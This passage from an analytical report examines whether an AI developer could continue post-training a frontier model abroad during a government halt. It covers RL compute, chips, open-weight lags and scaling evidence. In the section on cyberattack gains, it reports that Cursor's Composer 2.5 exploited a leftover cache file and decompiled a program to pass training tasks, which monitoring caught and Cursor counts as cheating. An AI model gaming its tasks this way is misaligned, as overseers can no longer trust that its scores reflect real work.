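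The supply of tasks is limited too. Kuaishou uses AI agents to turn public software projects into environments, and accepts one only if more than 90% of the expected tests run and the results are the same each time. Templates and a library of earlier solutions raised the success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%, and the company now has over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. It argues that a shortage of environments, reliable scores and good example rollouts limits its model more than the model's size does. Kuaishou didn't test this by training a larger model, so the claim is mostly a judgement. The audit of failed rollouts, however, is solid evidence that bad sandboxes can ruin a run.

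This bottleneck is less serious than it might seem for a developer moving abroad, because environments are software and a leading lab that already has a large collection can copy it. The copies may not run as reliably at the new site, since both of Kuaishou's main faults came from the way the sandboxes were set up on their host machines. A new site would probably bring new faults of the same sort, and the developer would need experienced engineers to find them. But the design tolerates outages. Cursor's rollout and sandbox services failed several times during the Composer 2 run, partly or completely, without stopping the training job.

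### Training on Huawei chips

The Shenzhen study is also relevant to which chips a site needs. V4-Pro reached 11.67% utilisation on the Ascend chips with publicly available training recipes. The team raised this to 34.22% by changing how it split the model across the chips, overlapping communication with calculation, and rewriting many of the low-level programs that run on each chip. That is near the top of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining and fine-tuning on Nvidia's H800.

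A developer could therefore do some post-training in a data centre without any Nvidia chips, which widens the choice of sites. But the study covers only continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, on operations research problems such as scheduling and transport planning, and the institute leaves agentic RL for future work. Its long stability test, on 128 chips, used the smaller V4-Flash model. These results are good evidence for the trainer's half of the work but provide very little evidence about generating rollouts, which strains a chip's memory more than its arithmetic.

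Changing chips would also take time. Without the Shenzhen team's improvements, the job would have needed almost three times as many chips to run at the same speed. Cursor's training programs run only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and some of its settings were very sensitive. When Cursor used a faster, less exact method of division in one number format, training broke down after about a hundred steps. A developer that moved a tuned RL system to Huawei hardware could expect similar problems, under time pressure.

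### Experiments before the final run

The final run produces the model a company releases, but companies use much more computing than that run needs. They also test ideas on small models, generate training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated what share of spending on research computing went to final runs at three companies, counting both pretraining and post-training as part of the final run.

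| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about ten dollars on research computing in total, Z.ai about eight and MiniMax about four. The MiniMax figure is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training computation comes from a rough guess for one video model, and without its video models, the share of research computing spending that went to final runs drops to around 12%. The estimates are in dollars, not FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

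If the same ratios applied to post-training alone, a 60-day final run on 1,900 H100s and the other work it requires would together occupy those chips for nine to 20 months. That would make a small site much less attractive, but the estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a site limited to post-training could skip a large share of the experiments. It wouldn't need to compare designs for a new network, test mixtures of pretraining data or predict how a larger model would perform. Denain and Wu don't divide research spending between pretraining and post-training, so nobody outside these companies can say how much this would save.

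The remaining experiments are for RL itself. The developer must learn which tasks teach the model something, whether the scores reward the right behaviour and which settings keep training stable. It can do much of this on small models. Cursor, for instance, tested the value of continued pretraining on a model with 30 billion parameters before applying it to one with a trillion. Small experiments can also run at many separate sites, so the developer doesn't need a large building even if its research budget is large.

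Copying other companies would also save some computation. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a smaller share on experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that a company can also use several times less computation by training on a stronger model's answers, though it would probably still need its own environments and RL runs. Neither approach would help the hypothetical developer much, because it already has one of the best models. There may be no stronger model to learn from, and it would be trying methods that nobody has published.

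The site's requirements may depend most on how far the developer had got with its RL experiments before the halt. A developer that had finished them could go abroad with a tested recipe and do little more than the final run. One that had only just started would need several times as much computing and would have to do research away from most of its staff and chips.

### Where the base model comes from

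The developer can use its own base model if it can get the file out of the country. Otherwise, it can start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, as Cursor did. "Whether a move abroad escapes the home state's authority" discusses the legal side of taking the file abroad.

Using an open-weight model means giving up some capability. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

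*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a more recent comparison, gives a slightly shorter lag. It measures how many days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow furniture being assembled in photographs.

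All of these estimates compare models after post-training, so they don't show how far apart the base models are, which is what matters to a developer that plans to do its own post-training. If open-weight models are behind mainly because their makers do too little RL, as DeepSeek has suggested, a lab with better methods could make up part of the gap. But the estimates also leave out unreleased models. The hypothetical developer has just finished a new base model, so it would probably lose more than four months of progress by switching to an open-weight one.

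Developers decide whether to release more open-weight models. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI noted that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta, once the best-known supporter of open models, reportedly planned to keep its next one closed at first. But companies cannot take back models already downloaded. Even if a halt stopped a developer from exporting its own parameters, the developer could still have an open base model only a few months older than its own.

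### How much computing lies outside the frontier labs

At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing power were probably using less than half of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates the world total at roughly 16 million H100 equivalents, a measure that counts a faster chip as several H100s. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these, Anthropic probably over a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned around a third of the total, but their frontier labs used perhaps half of that.

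That leaves more than eight million H100 equivalents. An RL run on 1,900 H100s would use about 0.02% of them. Even a run on 107,000, the highest estimate for V4-Pro if it had the same post-training ratio as Cursor's Composer 2.5, would use little more than 1%.

Far fewer are available, because other companies already use most of these chips for things like recommending videos, generating images and running open-weight models. Epoch AI's estimate also counts chips by user rather than location, so the eight million include many in the developer's own country. Supply was tight in 2026, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May.

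A lab with enough money can still get a large site quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Both companies are American, and no government objected. But renting is normal in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, and MiniMax rents all of its research computing.

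The spare share may shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and their holdings are growing faster than the total. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20% and grew a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. A halt would change this, since labs that had to stop training would need fewer chips, unless they used the freed chips to serve more customers.

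## Capability gains on an unchanged base model

The third claim is that large capability gains are still possible without changing the base model. The best evidence is that developers have repeatedly used post-training to make a model much more capable without pretraining a new one. The gains are clearest in coding, mathematics and other work that a program can score, though some published comparisons overstate them.

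### What a fair comparison needs

To measure what post-training adds, a tester should compare models with the same base, the same tools, and the same amount of computation per answer. Published comparisons rarely match all three.

An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 in its own harness on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software faults in several programming languages, and the model scored 65.1%. Its maker, Moonshot, reports 73.0%. Harness and test settings therefore changed the score by about eight points without any training. Training in a single harness can also make a model overfit to it, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, so Kuaishou varies the names of the tools and the format of their output during training. If a developer trains and tests in the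 same harness, part of the score may come from this overfitting.

The apparent gain from post-training also depends on the baseline. A raw base model does badly as an agent without instructions for using its tools, so even light training can look like a huge improvement. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that base models with only a light harness already solve many agentic tasks, and that post-training mainly makes them succeed more reliably.

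The computation a model uses while answering can matter even more. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 with very high scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, o3 in its most expensive setting made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and cost about 100 times as much as the version OpenAI released four months later, which scored much lower.

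The cleanest comparisons test one model at different points in the same RL run. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) does this for a small model on six benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and agent tasks. The model scored higher after RL while writing fewer tokens, so longer answers can't explain the gain. Microsoft AI (2026) tracked MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of RL steps, and the model's scores on competition mathematics, hard programming problems and software repair kept rising. Microsoft chose not to train the model to imitate a stronger one, so RL is the likely source of the improvement. Scores rose roughly log-linearly, meaning each equal gain required multiplying the number of steps by the same factor.

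### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 are the most important example because they were at the frontier and improved at many kinds of work. If Kourabi and Patel are right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the GPT-4o base, about 18 months of progress came from further training of that base.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's estimates, made around the time each model was released, were about nine minutes for GPT-4o, 40 minutes for o1, an hour and a half for o3 and two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. The time horizon grew 15-fold in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. This growth doesn't reflect post-training alone, because the later models also reason at length before they act.

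The shared base is plausible but not well established. Kourabi and Patel give no source for it, and OpenAI keeps the relationships between its models secret. Before GPT-5 was released, AI Futures Project tried to infer these relationships from each model's price and knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), assuming that models with different cutoffs rarely share a base. It concluded that o1 and the December 2024 version of o3 were built on GPT-4o, but that the o3 released in April 2025 was built on a newer base, GPT-4.1.

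This is also guesswork. The group's leading guess was that OpenAI would build GPT-5 on GPT-4.5, a much larger model. That was probably wrong, since Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor. The two accounts of o3 could both be roughly right if GPT-4.1 was GPT-4o with more next-token training on newer data. AI Futures Project considers such updates plausible but would count the result as a new base model.

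Better evidence appeared in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where OpenAI's chief scientist reported how well the company's base models predict text, measured by log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. Lower values mean better predictions.

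OpenAI measured 13 models on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the probability a model typically gave the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The data don't prove that o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model, but whether they do matters less, because any new base models in that period were hardly better at predicting OpenAI's code.

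GPT-4.5, from February 2025, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, support the same conclusion, since they have similar log-perplexity but differ in capability. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and an Epoch AI analyst quoted by Transformer believes that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands, well above the best Anthropic model in the same comparison.

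These measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. The test covers only code, so it could miss improvements in other subjects. GPT-4o introduced a new tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide an improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The new tokeniser wouldn't affect comparisons between GPT-4o and later models that kept it.

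The hypothetical developer might find OpenAI's progress hard to repeat, since its model would be large and newly pretrained. According to Epoch AI, scaling up post-training takes a lot of experiments and good data, especially on larger, newer models, which is why OpenAI didn't simply post-train GPT-4.5.

### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor's coding model Composer 2, released in March 2026, is much better documented. Cursor, an American company, chose Kimi K2.5 as the base model after comparing candidates on how well they predicted the company's code, their programming knowledge and how well they tracked changing information. Cursor then continued pretraining the model, mostly on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the length to 256,000, and a little supervised fine-tuning followed.

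Cursor then ran RL on tasks like those its customers request, in the same harness customers use, and moved towards harder tasks as training went on. It also trained the model to summarise its own work during long tasks, by applying the final reward to the summaries as well as the actions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says this led to fewer errors than using a separate prompt to produce the summaries. A length penalty taught the model to finish easy tasks quickly while still thinking at length about hard ones.

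| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | None | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 76.8% |

Composer 2's gain is 25 points on CursorBench, 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench, and between 1 and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. CursorBench, where the gain is largest, is also the test that most resembles the training. It favors Composer 2 because Cursor built it from its own engineers' coding sessions and runs it in its own harness.

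CursorBench may also be the more informative test. Its median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten on the SWE-bench tests, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. SWE-bench Multilingual leaves less room to improve, since even GPT-5.4 scored only three points above Composer 2. The Terminal-Bench result is the most convincing, because Cursor didn't design the test and the gain is still 11 points when measured against Moonshot's own score.

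The comparison probably understates what post-training as a whole added. The Kimi K2.5 that Cursor tested was almost certainly Moonshot's finished, already post-trained model, because Moonshot reports scores for it on the same agent tests, so the table shows what Cursor's training added to Moonshot's. However, some of the gain came from continued pretraining, and Cursor doesn't publish separate scores for the model before RL.

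An American company had therefore brought a Chinese base model close to the best American coding models.

Composer 2.5 was released two months after Composer 2, and Cursor confirms that both use the same checkpoint. All of the improvement therefore came from later training, which again included continued pretraining. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained must rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

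Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to *Model Drop*. These scores are about six and eight points above Composer 2's, if both models took the same version of Terminal-Bench. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 80.5% and 69.4%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly below Composer 2.5 on the first test and 13 points above it on the second. Composer 2.5 also came third on a coding-agent index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so the gain isn't limited to Cursor's own tests. Two months of further work on the same base model had kept Cursor near the frontier of coding agents.

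### Specialised training in operations research

The Shenzhen team trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro without RL and achieved a more specialised gain. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that the model's average score on four operations research benchmarks rose from 70.16% to 77.33%, where a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Fine-tuning alone, on about 10,000 examples, brought it to 76.74%.

Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 43.91% to 61.93%. That benchmark checks whether the model has written a planning problem as equations with the same structure as a reference solution. On OptiBench, which tests problems described in ordinary language, the score rose by only 0.17 points.

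The team's experiments on the smaller V4-Flash suggest that the training mostly taught the model what kind of answer the tests required. Without worked examples in the prompt, training raised Flash's average from 60.5% to 71.8%. With five examples, the original model averaged 76.0% and the trained one 79.2%, a gain of three points instead of 11. The original model with examples also did better than the trained model without them, so a user could have obtained most of the improvement by writing a better prompt.

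More training on the specialty wasn't always better. With 50,000 uncleaned fine-tuning examples, Flash's score on OptiBench fell from 63.3% to 58.7%. Continued pretraining on operations research text alone lowered general benchmark scores by 10 to 15 points and didn't improve the specialised scores. Mixing in general text prevented most of this loss.

### Broad and narrow gains

A narrow gain improves a model only at the kind of task it practised, while a broad gain extends to quite different tasks. The operations research gain is mostly narrow. V4-Pro's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, also rose from 70% to 87%, but that is only five more problems out of 30. Composer 2 is harder to classify because Cursor trained it entirely for coding, a wide field, and published results only for coding.

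OpenAI's gains were broad. On GDPval, a test of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's. Typical tasks are filing a tax return for an invented person or preparing slides for a client. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2's work was as good or better about 71% of the time. GPT-4o's figure was around 12% in OpenAI's first results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) claims leading results in coding, mathematics, writing, health and vision. That source is promotional, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four general measures, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

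Open-weight models provide a more systematic estimate. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured prediction on code, web pages or other text. Roughly half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than better prediction, most likely post-training.

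Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed frontier models. One reason for doubt is that open-weight developers can copy stronger closed models, which a developer at the frontier cannot do.

A broad gain may also be the sum of many narrow gains. Labs pay specialists in finance, medicine and law to design tasks and decide how to score them, and Kourabi and Patel attribute models' better slides and spreadsheets directly to RL on such tasks. If they are right, a developer abroad could keep improving its model in any field for which it has good RL environments, but a small site would limit how many fields it could train the model in at once.

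### Gains in AI research and cyberattack

A government that orders a halt for safety reasons would probably care less about how broadly a model improves than about whether it gains a few dangerous abilities. A model that gets better only at AI research or at breaking into computers could defeat the purpose of the halt, while one that gets better at preparing tax returns does little to defeat it.

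AI research is a particular concern because a model that is good at it could help build its successor. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that agentic coding matters most for starting such a feedback loop, and favours METR's time horizon as a measure because its tasks resemble that work. By this standard, the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was in an area that would worry a government. So was Composer's, since much AI research consists of changing large programs, running them and finding out why they failed.

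But an agent can be good at coding without being good at frontier research. METR (2026) notes that existing tests of whether agents can improve AI training algorithms often don't reflect frontier work, and that most lack a human score for comparison. An agent could do well on textbook problems and still fail to improve methods that experts have already optimised. METR also cites researchers' own estimates that AI makes them two to four times as productive, but these come with cautions in the original reports, and they don't show how much of the effect comes from post-training.

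There is less evidence that training on a fixed base improves cyberattack skills. Composer 2.5 learned some relevant skills that Cursor didn't intend to teach it. In one exercise, it was supposed to rebuild deleted code, but it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and recovered part of the missing code. In another, it decompiled a program into readable code to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools and treats them as cheating. Security researchers and attackers use the same techniques to study software whose source code they don't have.

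In March 2026, GPT-5.4 became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with the safeguards the company requires for "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says these safeguards build on its approach for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. But the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that OpenAI's pretraining had begun to improve again with GPT-5.3, so these models don't show whether post-training on the older base would have reached the same level.

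## How the base model limits further gains

A halt could last for years, and a developer that moved only post-training abroad would have to keep improving the same base model throughout. It could probably do so for a while, but each further gain from reinforcement learning (RL) takes much more computation than the last, and some abilities seem to depend mainly on pretraining.

### The S-shaped curve of reinforcement learning

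Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how a model's success rate changes as it gets more RL. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program can grade. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

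R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the computation used for RL so far, and R(C) is the success rate at that point.
- R_0 is the success rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, which the success rate approaches as computation grows without limit.
- C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises in the middle.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches 40%, the halfway point, after 10,000 GPU-hours. If B is 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe, the model reaches 56% after 30,000 hours, a gain of 36 points. The next 70,000 hours add only 3.6 points, bringing it to 59.6%.

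The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results were close to the prediction, so a developer can estimate fairly early where a run will level off.

The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and the ceiling also depends on the training method. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% just by using more precise numbers to calculate the model's last layer. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 also raised it, as did larger batches. Many other popular techniques mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. A developer whose run has levelled off may therefore still improve the same base model with a better training method.

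A better base model also helped. Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed its score with a sixth of the RL computation. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show exactly what made Scout better. But a developer with only one base model couldn't switch to a better one.

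The ceiling is hard to see from the early part of a run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both the S-curve and a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of its own RL runs. The two fits were often almost identical. When the runs continued to step 350, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. The roughly log-linear gains that Microsoft reported for MAI-Thinking-1 could therefore be the middle of an S-curve, before it levels off.

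### What each further gain costs

A developer might run out of computation it can afford long before it reached a ceiling set by the base model. Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that this would soon happen to the whole industry.

The argument starts from two graphs of scores on the AIME mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times more computation for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so climbing from 20% to 80% would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more RL computation. OpenAI's later graph for o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL computation increased 10,000-fold.

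Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, was probably built from the model known as Sonnet 3.6. When both wrote answers of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning that used about 30 times as many tokens. The developer or its customers must pay for those tokens every time they use the model.

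Early increases in RL added little to total training computation because developers started with so little RL. If RL grows tenfold from 1% of pretraining computation to 10%, the total rises by only about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimates that matching the improvement between two GPT generations, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, would take about a million times more RL. That estimate combines the o1 graphs with older research on trading training for answering time, so it is much less certain than the figure of 10,000.

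Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that many gains from RL depend on longer outputs, but disputes how expensive RL has to be. One objection is that the slopes come from only a few points on graphs with no numbers on the computation axis. Ord found a version of the o1 graphs with a relative scale, which partly answers this, but the data still come from one company's early models and one kind of test.

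The second objection is that RL methods have improved. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope in Ord's graphs would cut the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. However, Khatri and colleagues used far less computation than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, and their recipe's advantage might shrink at larger scale.

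Cursor's models also give some evidence that returns have improved. Judging by the shares of computation it reported, Cursor put about 1.9 times as much training into Composer 2.5 as into Composer 2. At the rate in the o1 graphs, this would add about four points to a test score. Composer 2.5 gained about six points on one coding test and eight on another. The comparison is rough because the tests are different and continued pretraining contributed to the gain.

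Epoch AI also agrees with Ord that some of RL's gains take a lot of computation to use. RL makes certain tasks solvable for the first time, including many of METR's long software tasks, which earlier models could not complete however much computation they used while answering. The exchange rate between training and answering time therefore doesn't apply to these tasks. But the trained model completes them largely by writing longer outputs, which require more computation each time.

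Epoch AI doubts that this expense will last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December for the same score. The developer abroad could get some of these savings by training its model to reason more briefly or by using better software, but it would miss others, because part of the fall in cost comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones.

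In the V4-Pro example, a developer abroad would need 1,900 H100s for 60 days to run RL with a tenth of the model's pretraining computation. Increasing that RL computation tenfold would take 19,000 H100s for 60 days, or 1,900 for 20 months. At Ord's rate, this increase would add about 15 points to a benchmark score that was already in the middle range. A method that doubled the rate would add about 30.

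### Whether RL creates abilities or sharpens them

If RL can only make a model use its existing abilities more reliably, the base model sets a firm limit on what RL can achieve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while a high pass@1024 means it can find a correct answer to most problems, even if most of its attempts fail.

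Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions when each model gets many attempts at a problem. They concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning the base model can already produce. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some other researchers found that RL combines old skills into new ones, while others found that it does so on some problems and fails completely on others.

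RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@1024. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. Its pass@1 is 5.5%, and with 1,024 attempts it would almost certainly solve both. After RL, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts but no longer uses the method the second one needs, so pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

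The team also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after RL. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24 before RL. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster.

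This doesn't prove that RL invented those strategies, since a strategy the base model uses once in 200 attempts would usually be missing from a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that pass@k can rise even when RL only makes rare existing strategies more common.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows no trade-off between the average score and the best score among several attempts, since both rose throughout RL. Cursor concludes that the training expanded the range of problems the model could solve. This evidence is important because it comes from a trillion-parameter model doing realistic work. But the proof by Cheng and colleagues also applies here, because an untrained agent rarely completes long coding tasks, and RL may have made rare successes common. A rise over a small number of attempts would also be compatible with the finding of Yue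 and colleagues, which is about large numbers of attempts.

Whether RL creates new abilities or only sharpens existing ones may matter less to a government than it seems. Suppose an agent has to take 100 steps without a serious mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes about 0.6% of such tasks. At 99.5%, it finishes about 61%. RL that only made each step more reliable in this way would make a previously useless agent useful for these tasks.

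Sharpening adds less when a program can easily check the result, as with a mathematical proof, because a user can run the base model thousands of times and keep the answer that passes. It adds much more when each attempt is expensive or a failure does harm, as when an agent is working on a live computer system. Even if the base model limits what can ever be done, sharpening could still make the model dangerously more reliable within that limit.

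### Pretraining and RL in chess

The most systematic evidence on how the base model affects later gains comes from a July 2026 study by Shen and colleagues. Pretraining dozens of frontier models to see how each responds to RL would be too expensive, so they used chess, which small models can learn and in which a program can check every move.

The chess experiment followed the stages of language-model training. In pretraining, a model learned to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. Each move took four tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. It then trained with RL on chess puzzles, receiving a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

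The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. It then studied 36 combinations of pretraining and RL using four of those sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. The test had 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty, but the team left the hardest level out of the overall scores because the models so rarely solved it.

Models with lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted human games better, scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.93 after a small amount of RL and 0.99 after a large amount. More RL did not erase the differences between base models, since pretraining loss predicted scores better after extensive RL than before RL.

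Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. For each model, the team measured how many points a tenfold increase in RL added. This number rose with the amount of pretraining data, with a correlation of 0.84, and slightly with model size. Shen and colleagues combined the two results in one formula:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the RL computation, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the points added by each tenfold increase in C_RL. A developer that can't pretrain again can increase only C_RL. A competitor with a better base model would start with a higher score and, if it used more pretraining data, would also gain more from each increase. The formula holds only while models are improving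 steadily, and even a strong model's progress slows near the top of an easy test.

The formula also gives the best share of a fixed amount of computation to use for RL, which rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but the training runs show the same trend. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew.

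At a 28% share, RL gets about two-fifths as much computation as pretraining. If the same ratio held for language models, a developer that had used a tenth as much computation on RL as on pretraining would lose little at first by being unable to pretrain. A developer already well past two-fifths would do better to put some of its computation into a new base model, but a halt would prevent that.

The effect of RL also depended on how hard the puzzle was. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which supports the view that RL can bring out moves that were nearly absent before. But on hard puzzles RL also more often strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured.

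These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models even as pass@1 rose. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same amount of RL did. RL made the two models that the team examined closely consider more candidate moves, but they looked hardly any further ahead and still had trouble with lines longer than five moves.

### How far the small experiments extend

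The same team checked the pattern on a language model with 1 billion parameters. It pretrained the model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions along the way. It then applied the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems to each version. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

In Cursor's trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, lower loss after continued pretraining also led to higher RL rewards. The better performance of Llama-4 Scout fits this pattern. The effect therefore has the same direction in chess, mathematics and coding, with models from 20 million to tens of billions of parameters.

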